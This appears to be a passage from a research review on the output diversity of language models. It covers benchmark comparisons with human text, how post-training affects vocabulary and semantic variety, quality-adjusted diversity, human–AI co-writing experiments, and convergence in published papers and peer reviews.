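Prompting for variety improved the diversity scores more than it widened the range of problems. When Gemini wrote 20 problems at once and was told to make them reflect diverse instructional values, its masked self-BLEU fell from 0.85 to 0.60, the human level. Its masked vector similarity was 0.46, slightly below the human 0.48. But across all the models and both prompting methods tested, calculation problems still made up 64% of the output, and the rarest kinds of problem stayed about as rare. A model can apparently reach human scores on both kinds of statistic without writing as wide a range of problems as people do.

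### Tasks on which models are more varied than people

*Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* (Guo, Shang and Clavel, 2024) compares six models of 7 to 12 billion parameters with human text on five tasks. Each model wrote one answer to each of 10,000 prompts, so the scores measure variety across prompts. Lexical diversity is the share of distinct items in a random sample of 40,000 words or phrases, averaged over lengths of one to three words. Syntactic and semantic diversity are average distances between sentences, as in the OPT experiment. The table gives the human score followed by the range for the six models.

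| Task | Lexical | Syntactic | Semantic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing Wikipedia | 67.1; 55.5–63.1 | 59.3; 58.8–68.2 | 47.1; 41.9–47.7 |
| Translation | 61.2; 57.2–59.4 | 56.4; 47.7–57.7 | 42.5; 42.2–44.0 |
| News summaries | 59.0; 61.8–65.6 | 46.3; 33.9–56.9 | 47.3; 43.9–46.7 |
| Dialogue | 40.3; 40.7–50.5 | 72.0; 60.2–69.9 | 44.4; 45.3–46.7 |
| Stories | 59.0; 52.3–56.9 | 65.4; 52.6–58.1 | 44.9; 41.9–43.9 |

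Stories are the only task on which every model scored below people on all three measures. On summaries and dialogue, every model used more varied words and phrases than people did. The dialogue result depends as much on the human text as on the models, because people scripted those conversations for learners of English and kept to everyday topics.

### Three years of releases

Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, looked for a trend over time in how similar models' answers are. They asked 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026 for unusual uses of ten common objects and for answers to 100 open-ended requests from real users. They divided the models into nine successive release periods and measured the distance between answer vectors when models from different providers answered the same prompt.

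The average distance fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40 for the object uses, and from about 0.34 to just above 0.32 for the user requests. To stop providers with many models from dominating, the researchers drew one model per provider in each period and refitted the trend 1,000 times, and every fitted line sloped downwards.

The study does not count words or phrases. Each model answered each prompt only once, so the results concern convergence between models and cannot show whether any one model has started to repeat itself more.

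Researchers disagree about what vector similarity measures. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) re-examined *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang and colleagues, 2025), which had treated high similarity between answers as a sign that models converge. Answers to the same prompt share a subject and often a format, so their vectors are close even when their ideas differ. Among pairs that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% still exceeded the similarity threshold of 0.8. The pairs in the original paper exceeded it two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains. Without human answers to the same prompts, we can't tell how much is unusual.

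Schaeffer and colleagues don't deny that models favour certain ideas. Of the 750 metaphors about time they collected from 15 models, 80.5% compared time to a river. Their objection also affects the level of similarity more than the trend Patel and colleagues found. All 68 models answered the same prompts, so similarity due to the shared prompts should be roughly constant over time.

The trend is more complicated when measures of wording are added. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied five families of open-weight models, taking one release per year from each for 2024 to 2026. They collected at least 30 usable answers per model to each of 279 prompts and compared them on 25 measures.

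Between different models, the distance between whole-answer vectors fell by 10%, which agrees with the earlier trend. But the distance based on BLEU phrase overlap rose by 1.2%, and the one based on matching individual sentences rose by 9.6%. Within a single model, 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly moved towards more similar answers. In these families, newer models repeat themselves more, but there is no sign that different models are converging on the same phrases.

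Qiu and colleagues also asked people to rate 90 pairs of answers for similarity of meaning. BLEU had a rank correlation of 0.54 with the ratings, compared with 0.42 for whole-answer vectors and 0.61 for sentence matching. Phrase overlap, which BLEU measures, may therefore be a better guide to content in ordinary model answers than in sets of deliberate paraphrases, although 90 pairs are too few to rank BLEU and whole-answer vectors with confidence. The trend is based on only five models a year, and their sizes and designs changed between releases.

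### Post-training and vocabulary

Comparing a tuned model with its own base model removes many of the differences that complicate comparisons with people. Guo and colleagues did this for their six model families on story writing. The tuned versions had higher lexical diversity but lower syntactic and semantic diversity, and syntactic diversity fell the most. In OLMo, the one model they followed stage by stage, instruction tuning changed diversity little. Lexical diversity rose and syntactic diversity fell during direct preference optimisation (DPO).

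Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues (2026), in *More Aligned, Less Diverse?*, seem to contradict this. They compared opening paragraphs of news stories by six base models from 2023, six newer tuned models, and the *New York Times* in both periods. The newspaper's diversity hardly changed, but the newer models had lower syntactic diversity than the older ones and much lower lexical diversity.

But the "lexical types" in this study are word classes in a detailed computer grammar of English, such as verbs that take a noun phrase as their object, rather than distinct words. Replacing one such verb with another can add a new word to the text but not a new class. Both studies could therefore be right, because a model could use more words from fewer classes. The classes most typical of the newer models are plain adjectives, common nouns and transitive verbs. Those most typical of the older models include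 the pronouns *I*, *you* and *we*, which news stories use mainly in quotations, and GPT-4o, one of the newer models, hardly quoted anyone.

The prompts also differed. The base models continued a headline and the first three words of the story, while the tuned models received the same words with instructions to write as a professional journalist and produce one paragraph of several sentences. These instructions discourage fragments and short sentences. Mistral 7B appears in both groups in different versions, and its share of sentences of up to 15 tokens fell from 38% in the base group to 4% in the tuned group. Some of the lost variety may therefore come from the instructions rather than the tuning. A higher diversity score also doesn't always mean that text is closer to human writing, because the 2023 models used more varied word classes than the newspaper did.

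Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed one 7-billion-parameter base model, Olmo 3, through several kinds of post-training, keeping the prompts and decoding settings the same. They generated 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, so their scores measure variety within prompts. The average distance between answer vectors fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 and 0.11 in the two fully tuned versions, while the variety of words and phrases stayed stable or rose. For stories, the phrase-variety score rose from 0.23 to 0.80 in one version while the vector distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

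That phrase score, expectation-adjusted distinct-n, divides the number of distinct n-grams by the number that random draws would produce. For C draws from a vocabulary of V equally common items, the expected number is

V × [1 − (1 − 1/V)^C]

The adjustment is meant to remove the effect of length, but it does very little in short texts. With a vocabulary of 50,000, the expected number of distinct items under the formula is 990 in 1,000 draws and about 7,390 in 8,000. Real text is far more repetitive, so longer answers still tend to score lower. The base model's 0.23 is so low that its stories may have run on or fallen into loops, especially at the temperature of 0.6 used for all models. Part of the apparent gain in vocabulary could then come from reduced repetition. However, Karouzos and colleagues report that output length doesn't explain how their models rank in diversity.

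Guo and colleagues' result is less vulnerable to this problem. They drew 40,000 phrases from 10,000 stories, or about four per story, so repetition within a story has little effect unless the story repeats the same text throughout.

The effect of tuning also depends on the task. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) found that preference tuning made four-token sequences less varied in computer programs but more varied in stories.

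| Study | Comparison | Text | What it counts | Level | After tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Base and tuned versions of six models | Stories | Words and short phrases | Across prompts | Rises |
| Gude and colleagues | 2023 base models and newer tuned models | News paragraphs | Grammatical word classes | Across prompts | Falls |
| Karouzos and colleagues | Training stages of one model | 15 tasks | Words and short phrases | Within prompts | Stable or rises |
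| Shypula and colleagues | Training stages of several models | Programs | Four-token sequences | Within prompts | Falls |
| Shypula and colleagues | Training stages of several models | Stories | Four-token sequences | Within prompts | Rises |

For stories, tuning increases variety by every count of words and phrases, though tuned models still scored below people in the five-task comparison. But variety in meaning fell, so someone using distinct-n alone would have seen only an improvement.

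"Post-training" also covers different procedures. One version of Olmo 3 learned from the worked answers of only two other models and lost 62% of its vector diversity during instruction tuning. Another, trained on answers from more sources, lost 38% during instruction tuning and a further 23 points during DPO. The two ended with similar diversity, at 38% and 34% of the base model's. Versions that skipped both stages and learned only from automatic rewards kept 93% on average but were much less accurate.

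### Counting only good answers

Random tokens are maximally varied but useless, so Shypula and colleagues argue that a diversity measure should count only answers that are also good. They call this effective diversity. Suppose a base model writes 32 programs, of which 4 run, and each of the 4 does something different. A tuned model also writes 32 programs, of which 28 run, and those 28 do 14 different things. Half of the tuned model's working programs are repeats, but it gives the user 14 useful options instead of 4.

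One study of output diversity used 108 open-ended programming tasks and 100 story prompts, with 32 answers generated for each. A program counts as valid if it runs on every test input without an error, and two valid programs count as the same if they always give the same outputs. For stories, a judging model scores quality and similarity.

The table compares preference-tuned models with models that have only had instruction tuning. The differences are in standard deviations, and a positive figure means the preference-tuned models scored higher.

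| Measure | All programs | Valid programs only | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of four-token sequences | −0.83 | −0.05 | +1.48 |
| Variety according to a neural model | −1.86 | −1.39 | −2.39 |
| Share or score of good answers | +0.97 | – | +2.36 |
| Effective diversity | +0.77 | −1.31 | +1.54 |

Preference-tuned models scored higher on effective diversity in both domains, although a neural measure that ignored quality rated their output as much less varied. Anyone who wants a few usable ideas therefore has good reason to prefer these models. The objection to ignoring quality also applies to many of the results above, because a base model's variety may consist largely of errors.

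The middle column shows that, among programs that run, the preference-tuned models repeated the same behaviour more often. Their four-token sequences were about as varied as before tuning, so counting these sequences did not reveal the loss of diversity found by running the programs.

The scoring rule for programs is also less strict than the idea behind it. It compares answers in pairs and counts a working program and a broken one as different. A set of 32 identical working programs scores 0, but the score is 0.52 if half of the programs are broken and the other half work and are identical. These mixed pairs are most common when half of the programs work, so a model that goes from 10% working programs to 50% scores higher even if it produces no new behaviour.

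The story score has no such flaw, but it depends heavily on the weight given to quality. It multiplies the two stories' quality ratings together, then multiplies the result by their dissimilarity. Two stories with a quality of 0.5 each and a similarity of 0.2 score 0.20, while two with a quality of 0.9 each and a similarity of 0.6 score 0.32. The second pair scores higher although its stories are three times as similar. If the judging model favors typical text, as human raters do, conventional stories get a further advantage.

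### Tasks that call for uniform answers

For some tasks, users want uniform answers. Someone who asks for 17 × 24 should get 408 every time, although different ways of working it out may be welcome. Someone who asks for ten stories wants different plots and settings, not one plot retold ten times in different words. A drop in a diversity score is therefore a loss only if the task calls for the kind of variety that decreased.

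Karouzos and colleagues estimated how much of the lost variety came from removing wrong answers by measuring the fall in vector diversity over all answers and then over correct answers only. The fall that remains in the second measurement shows that the correct answers themselves became less varied.

| Task | Share of the fall that remains among correct answers |
|---|---|
| Python functions (HumanEval) | Less than 10% |
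| Basic Python problems (MBPP) | 38% |
| Maths problems | 57–64% |
| Following instructions about format (IFEval) | 83% |

Nearly all of the variety lost on HumanEval came from errors, whereas most of the variety lost on the maths and formatting tasks did not. The vectors may still understate narrowing in code, because the tuned models' correct HumanEval solutions were quite uniform on a second measure, which compares program structure.

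Creative writing has no wrong answers to remove, yet the vector distance between stories written for the same prompt still fell by 63% after tuning. A judging model preferred the tuned models' stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons, so an evaluation that reported only this win rate would have missed the loss of diversity. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026), by the same team, reports a similar trade-off. After Llama-3.1-8B was trained on news summaries written by a larger model, a judge preferred its summaries to human-written ones 83% of the time, up from 16% for the base model. The paper found that this kind of training also causes the output to collapse onto a few forms.

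### One attempt and many

Loss of variety among answers can be a practical problem even on tasks with a single correct answer. A common way to improve accuracy is to generate several answers and take the most frequent one. This helps if a model's wrong answers differ from one another while its correct answers agree, but it can't help if the model gives the same answer every time.

On the GSM8K maths problems, the Olmo 3 base model was right 56% of the time on one attempt, and a majority vote over 16 attempts added 24 percentage points. The tuned version that reasons before answering was right 93% of the time on one attempt, and voting added 0.4 points. All the versions solved 94% to 97% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts. Post-training therefore mostly made success more reliable and did not much change which problems the model could solve at all.

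These figures alone don't show that low diversity made voting useless, because a model that is right 93% of the time can gain at most 7 points. A comparison at equal accuracy is more informative. On algebra problems, two versions were each right about 49% of the time on one attempt. Voting added 15 points for the version whose correct answers were twice as varied and 7 points for the other. The version that gained 7 points was a reasoning model that the researchers had prevented from reasoning, so its training and unusual setting may also have contributed to its smaller gain.

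On HumanEval, one tuned version started lower than the other but overtook it with more attempts:

| Version | Solved on one attempt | Solved at least once in 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 81.2% | 98.2% |
| Reasons first | 87.7% | 95.7% |

The second has higher single-attempt accuracy, but it is the worse choice for someone who can run 16 programs and keep the one that works.

The diversity statistic behind these results measures the distance between vectors. Word and phrase variety was stable or rising while this distance fell, so a phrase count would probably not have predicted which models gain from repeated attempts. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, majority voting was less accurate than a single attempt for every model, because the most frequent answer was often the misconception.

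### Repetition across prompts

Effective diversity and success over many attempts are both calculated for each prompt and then averaged, so neither can measure repetition across prompts. Suppose a model has five good plots and uses all five for each of 100 story prompts, changing only the names and the setting. Each prompt gets five distinct, well-written stories, so effective diversity is high. But the 500 stories contain only five plots, and a user who asks about a lighthouse may get the same plot as one who asks about a spaceship.

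The programming score also ignores wording. Two programs with different outputs count as different even if they share every comment and variable name, and any program that runs counts as valid. These choices suit a user who needs working code, but if a developer collects the programs as training data, the next model also learns from the shared text.

Effective diversity also doesn't compare a model with people. A tuned model can produce more distinct good answers than its base model and still leave out most of what human writers would produce. Tan and colleagues come closest to making this comparison. They kept only acceptable texts and still found less variety than in human work, but their comparisons stay within one maths unit or writing assignment. The story comparison by Guo and colleagues measures variety across prompts against a human baseline, but it doesn't remove bad stories first.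 To answer the objection directly, a study would need to give people and models the same large set of prompts, apply the same quality check to all the responses, and measure diversity over the pooled texts that pass.

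## Studies of text that people write with models

Much model-generated text reaches readers only after a person has chosen it, edited it or added to it. That person might restore the variety that the model's output lacks, or might pass on its repetitive patterns. Randomised experiments can show which happens, but only for small groups and short texts. Studies of published writing cover far more text but cannot control who uses a model.

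### Essays written with GPT-3 and InstructGPT

Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, hired 38 native English speakers with writing or copy-editing experience through the freelance site Upwork. The topics were ten questions that the *New York Times* had put to students, such as whether colleges should pay their athletes. In each session, a writer produced three essays of about 300 words, each on a different topic. They wrote one alone, one with the base model GPT-3, and one with InstructGPT, which OpenAI had tuned on human feedback. The order of the settings and the topics were random. This gave ten essays per topic in each setting, or 300 in all.

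Writers pressed the tab key to see five short continuations, which they could accept, edit or ignore. They had to do this at least five times per essay, but on average they did it about nine times and accepted a suggestion about 70% of the time. The software logged every keystroke, so Padmakumar and He could calculate how much of each essay came from the model, which was 36% with GPT-3 and 32% with InstructGPT. They sampled both models at a temperature of 0.9 without top-p truncation so that decoding would not itself narrow the suggestions.

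The table gives the repeated share of phrases (one minus the distinct share) over all 100 essays in each setting.

| Phrase length | Alone | With GPT-3 | With InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 88.1% | 88.4% | 88.5% |
| 2 words | 39.8% | 41.5% | 42.1% |
| 3 words | 10.2% | 11.4% | 13.1% |
| 4 words | 2.7% | 3.3% | 4.7% |
| 5 words | 0.9% | 1.2% | 2.3% |

The relative difference grows with phrase length. InstructGPT hardly affects the repeated share for single words, but raises it to about 1.75 times the original for four-word phrases and about 2.5 times for five-word phrases. Essay length does not explain this, because the InstructGPT essays were the shortest, averaging 368 words, compared with 376 for essays written alone and 381 for those written with GPT-3.

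Concentration shows the same pattern. Padmakumar and He plotted the share of each collection taken up by its 50 most common phrases. For phrases of one to three words, this share was almost identical in the three settings, but for phrases of four and five words it was higher in the InstructGPT essays. Many of these longer phrases came from the question. *Keep up with the news* occurs 14 times in the InstructGPT essays and 6 times in the essays people wrote alone, where the common phrases are more often generic, such as *but on the other hand*.

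The differences for four- and five-word phrases were significant in a chi-squared test. But the test assumes independent counts, and counts of overlapping phrases are not independent. For example, someone who copies *wrong to focus on animal welfare* into an essay adds two five-word phrases at once.

The InstructGPT essays also compressed better. The compression program LZMA shrank them to 29.3% of their original size, compared with 30.2% for the GPT-3 essays and 30.5% for essays written alone. Zlib, another compressor, gave the same order. But the reported gzip figures put GPT-3 lowest, at 34.1%, and InstructGPT at 35.0%, which contradicts the paper's text. This is probably a misprint, because gzip and zlib use the same compression method, and swapping the two gzip figures would bring them within 0.1 points of the zlib results.

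The essays also became more alike in content. Padmakumar and He had GPT-3.5 summarise each essay as a list of key points, then measured how much the list's wording overlapped with the lists for other essays on the same topic. The average overlap was 0.154 for essays written alone, 0.158 with GPT-3 and 0.166 with InstructGPT. The rise of about 8% with InstructGPT was statistically significant, but the difference between GPT-3 and writing alone was not.

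Writers used the two models about equally, so the amount of model text cannot explain the contrast between them. A difference in the suggestions can, since the five continuations InstructGPT offered at a time overlapped with one another nearly twice as much as GPT-3's (0.20 against 0.11). According to the keystroke logs, the extra repetition was in the model's part of the essays, and the writers' own sentences repeated phrases about as often as essays written without a model. People therefore kept the model's repetitive text but did not become more repetitive in their own writing, at least in sessions that usually took less than an hour.

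The experiment tested only one model of each kind, so it cannot prove that tuning on feedback caused the difference. GPT-3 also reduced diversity on at least one measure, since essays written with either model used fewer distinct sequences of parts of speech. Trott adds in *Language models and language change* that both models are now outdated and that writing in the experiment's editor differs from how most people use language models today.

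### The check on essay quality

The InstructGPT essays might have been less varied because they were better or worse than the others. To check, Padmakumar and He picked one random essay per topic from each setting and rated it for relevance, grammar and depth of discussion. They appear to have done the rating themselves.

| Average rating | Alone | With GPT-3 | With InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
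| Relevance | 4.30 | 4.15 | 4.10 |
| Grammar | 4.00 | 4.10 | 4.00 |
| Depth of discussion | 3.95 | 3.85 | 3.80 |

They found no clear difference, but ten essays per setting are enough to rule out only a large change in quality. If ratings typically varied by 0.7 points from one essay to another, the averages of two settings would have to differ by more than 0.6 points to stand out from chance.

Generative perplexity, where lower is better, would have ranked the least varied essays best. Measured with GPT-2, perplexity was 25.1 for essays written alone, 22.1 for those written with GPT-3, and 20.3 for those written with InstructGPT.

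### Stories that rate better but resemble each other more

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) measured quality on a much larger scale. They asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. They randomly split the writers into three groups: 95 got no help, 100 could request one three-sentence story idea from GPT-4, and 98 could request up to five. Another 600 people then rated six stories each before learning whether the writers had used AI. After exclusions, 3,519 evaluations remained.

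Usefulness in this study means how well a story suits its audience and how likely it is to become a published book. The similarity score, from 0 to 100, compares a story's text vector with the average vector of the other stories in its group.

| Compared with no ideas | Novelty | Usefulness | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One idea available | +5.4% | +3.7% | +0.87 points |
| Up to five ideas available | +8.1% | +9.0% | +0.72 points |

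An editor comparing average ratings would choose the stories whose writers could request five ideas, and would not see from the ratings that these stories were more alike. Doshi and Hauser liken this to a social dilemma in which each writer does better with the ideas, but writers as a group produce a narrower range of stories. Quality improved mainly for people who had scored low on a separate creativity test.

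The increases in similarity amount to 10.7% and 8.9% of the range of scores among stories written without help. That range depends on the two most extreme stories, so these percentages are hard to compare with other studies. In absolute terms, both increases are under one point, but they are statistically significant. The stories with AI help were also about 5% more similar to GPT-4's ideas, which is a plausible cause of the increases. Schaeffer and colleagues' objection that vectors are close whenever texts share a prompt applies less here, because the unaided writers had the same instructions. But vectors still cannot distinguish shared plots from shared wording.

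### Student essays rewritten by a model

*Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (Inoshita, Omura and colleagues, March 2026) reports an experiment on 1,375 existing student essays about car-free cities and the US Electoral College, so no students took part. GPT-5-mini rewrote each essay under three prompts. The first simply asked for improvements, the second asked for a stronger argument with counterarguments, and the third asked the model to rewrite the essay in its own way. GPT-5 then scored every version three times, rating quality from 1 to 6 and five aspects of structure from 1 to 5.

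Average quality rose from 2.69 to 4.55, 4.23 and 4.74 respectively, an improvement of 3.8 to 4.8 standard deviations. GPT-5 may have favoured text from a closely related model, so the true gain could be smaller. The study measures convergence by the change in the variance of the structure scores.

| Aspect of structure | Improve | Strengthen argument | Rewrite freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links between ideas and paragraphs | −78% | −68% | −69% |
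| Originality of structure | −36% | −29% | −52% |
| Depth of argument | −47% | +89% | −52% |
| Range of viewpoints | +30% | +4% | +46% |
| Movement between abstract and concrete | +36% | +41% | +31% |

Inoshita and colleagues also compared each group's average structure scores. The rewritten essays were two to three times as far from the originals as from essays that GPT-5-mini had written from scratch.

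Texts can get more similar scores without becoming more alike. Under the first prompt, the average score for the third of essays with the weakest links rose from 2.09 to 4.07, while the average for the strongest third rose from 3.49 to 4.12. Almost every essay ended up with good links, but two well-linked essays can still make different arguments in different words. The study is therefore stronger evidence that rewriting evens out students' scores than that it makes their essays more alike.

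The study's most useful result for variety is that, on both topics, the same model narrowed the spread in depth of argument when it received a vague request and widened it when it received a specific one.

### Published text over time

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) examined more than 5 million web pages and found AI-generated text on almost none of them before 2022 but on nearly a quarter by August 2026. It does not measure how varied that text is.

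Counts of words that models favour do not measure variety either, and they go out of date quickly. Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026) analysed the full text of 14,262 papers from a conference on human-computer interaction, from 1982 to 2026, in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*. *Delve* became about nine times as frequent between 2022 and 2024 but was back to its earlier level by 2026.

Kosch and colleagues compared the variety of vocabulary in the first 1,500 words of conference papers from 2021–2023 and 2024–2026. MTLD rose by 18.9% and Yule's K fell by 12.7%, both of which indicate a more varied vocabulary. They conclude that the conference's prose did not become homogenised.

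However, both statistics measure variety within a paper, not similarity between papers. Yule's K also depends heavily on function words, whose share of the text fell from 41.6% to 38.6%. Kosch and colleagues attribute part of the change in style to compressed phrases, such as *user interface adaptation* in place of *adaptation of the user interface*. Dropping *of* and *the* can lower Yule's K even if authors use no new words, much as a shortage of function words did in Srivastava's GPT-2 models.

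In a separate test that does compare papers with one another, Kosch and colleagues repeatedly drew 25 papers from each year, took the first 2,000 words of each, and calculated the share of distinct four-word phrases that occurred in at least two papers. The share averaged 0.39% from 2009 to 2020, rose to between 0.42% and 0.45% in 2021–2025, and returned to 0.39% in 2026. ChatGPT cannot have started the rise, because the 2021 papers were submitted two years before its release. The test counts a phrase found in two papers the same as one found in twenty, so it could miss a few stock phrases becoming very common, which is the kind of change that the InstructGPT essays showed.

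Earlier versions of the test produced false trends. When Kosch and colleagues equalised only the number of words, the samples contained 31 papers for early years but 9 for recent ones. Fewer papers meant fewer chances of a match. The publisher's copyright notice also counted as shared phrasing. It appeared in 20 of the 25 papers drawn for 2020, but in 6% of papers from 2019.

Hubarava and Ineichen (2026), in *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era*, studied the abstracts of 638,937 preprints in artificial intelligence, statistics, quantitative biology and medicine. They fitted a trend to the monthly average of each language feature and estimated how much its slope changed in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. In all four fields, the trends shifted towards longer words and less variation in grammatical depth among an abstract's sentences.

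For variation in depth, the slope changed by 1.1 to 1.9 standard deviations per year. These are standard deviations of monthly averages, which vary much less than individual abstracts, so the change in a typical abstract may be modest. The maximum depth also turned downwards, which leaves sentence depths less room to vary. Hubarava and Ineichen say their results are consistent with more regular prose but do not directly demonstrate homogenisation.

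### Peer reviews of the same paper

Peer review allows a closer comparison because several people write about the same paper. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) uses 75,800 reviews from ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. A detector had labelled 21% of these reviews as AI-generated. The paper concludes that AI reviewers lack the diversity of perspectives found among human reviewers.

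Gusev (2026), in *Twice-Told Critiques*, argues that the similarity of whole reviews mixes wording with content, and compares the criticisms themselves. A language model listed the problems that each review raised and grouped the ones that matched. The overlap between two reviews is then

overlap = problems raised in both / problems in the shorter list

Average overlap at ICLR rose from 12.0% for the 2026 conference to 21.3% for 2027. The number of criticisms per review hardly changed, from 7.2 to 7.3, but a third review added 5.46 new problems in 2027, down from 6.12. Counting the criticisms in each review would not have revealed this loss.

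In these two years, pairs of reviews that a detector flagged as AI-generated or AI-edited overlapped by 4.5 points more than unflagged pairs for the same paper. To test whether a shared style made criticisms easier to match, Gusev had a model reword human reviews from before 2023. Polishing their language raised overlap by 0.5 points, and rewriting them from an outline raised it by 0.9, so style explains only part of the gap.

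Overlap also rose between unflagged reviews, from 10.8% to 14.5%. Some of those reviewers may have used models without leaving detectable traces, for example to find problems that they then described in their own words. The rise could also have other causes. Gusev used language models to match the criticisms and checked the results against other models but not against people. The level of overlap differed among the four models tested, but it rose from 2026 to 2027 with all of them.

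### Who writes, on what, and at what length

Differences between earlier and later texts can come from a change in how people write or in who is writing. The human-computer interaction conference published 637 papers in 2022 and 1,703 in 2026, so many of the later authors were probably new to it. Kosch and colleagues did not compare earlier and later papers by the same authors, which would have helped to separate the two explanations.

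A change in what people write about can also make texts more alike. Suppose two papers about AI share a certain phrase 5% of the time, and any other pair of papers shares it 1% of the time. If a fifth of all papers are about AI, a random pair shares the phrase 1.16% of the time. If AI papers grow to half of all papers, the figure rises to 2%, even though nobody writes differently.

Researchers can only partly test whether changes in the text come from changes in topics or authors. Kosch and colleagues could distinguish 2021–2023 papers from 2024–2026 papers fairly well using function words alone, so the style had changed as well as the subjects. The new style could still come from new authors. Hubarava and Ineichen found similar changes within separate topics, but did not estimate how much of the overall change came from a different mix of topics.

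Paper length also complicates the comparison. The conference replaced its page limit with a word limit in 2021, and the typical paper grew from 7,899 words in 2020 to 10,973 in 2026. Cutting every paper to its first 1,500 words equalizes length, but those words cover 41% of a typical paper from before 1996 and only 15.5% of one from 2018 or later. Much of an old paper is therefore compared with just the opening of a new one. This matters less for the recent change, since MTLD also rose by 17.7% when Kosch and colleagues used the full texts.

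Comparing reviews of the same paper removes differences in subject, but not differences between reviewers. Reviewers who use models may have less time or expertise, and might have raised the most obvious problems even without a model. Gusev checked for this in reviews from before ChatGPT and found that those with high detector scores did not overlap noticeably more than others. Reviewers who use models now may still differ from those earlier reviewers.

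Random assignment would deal with this problem. Gusev describes a trial at ICML 2026, another machine learning conference, that randomly assigned papers and reviewers to a policy banning language models or to one allowing limited use. Allowing limited use made reviews 5.5% to 7% longer and hardly affected scores or decisions. Because both groups have a similar mix of reviewers and papers, comparing how much criticisms overlap under each policy would show whether permitting models makes reviews more alike.
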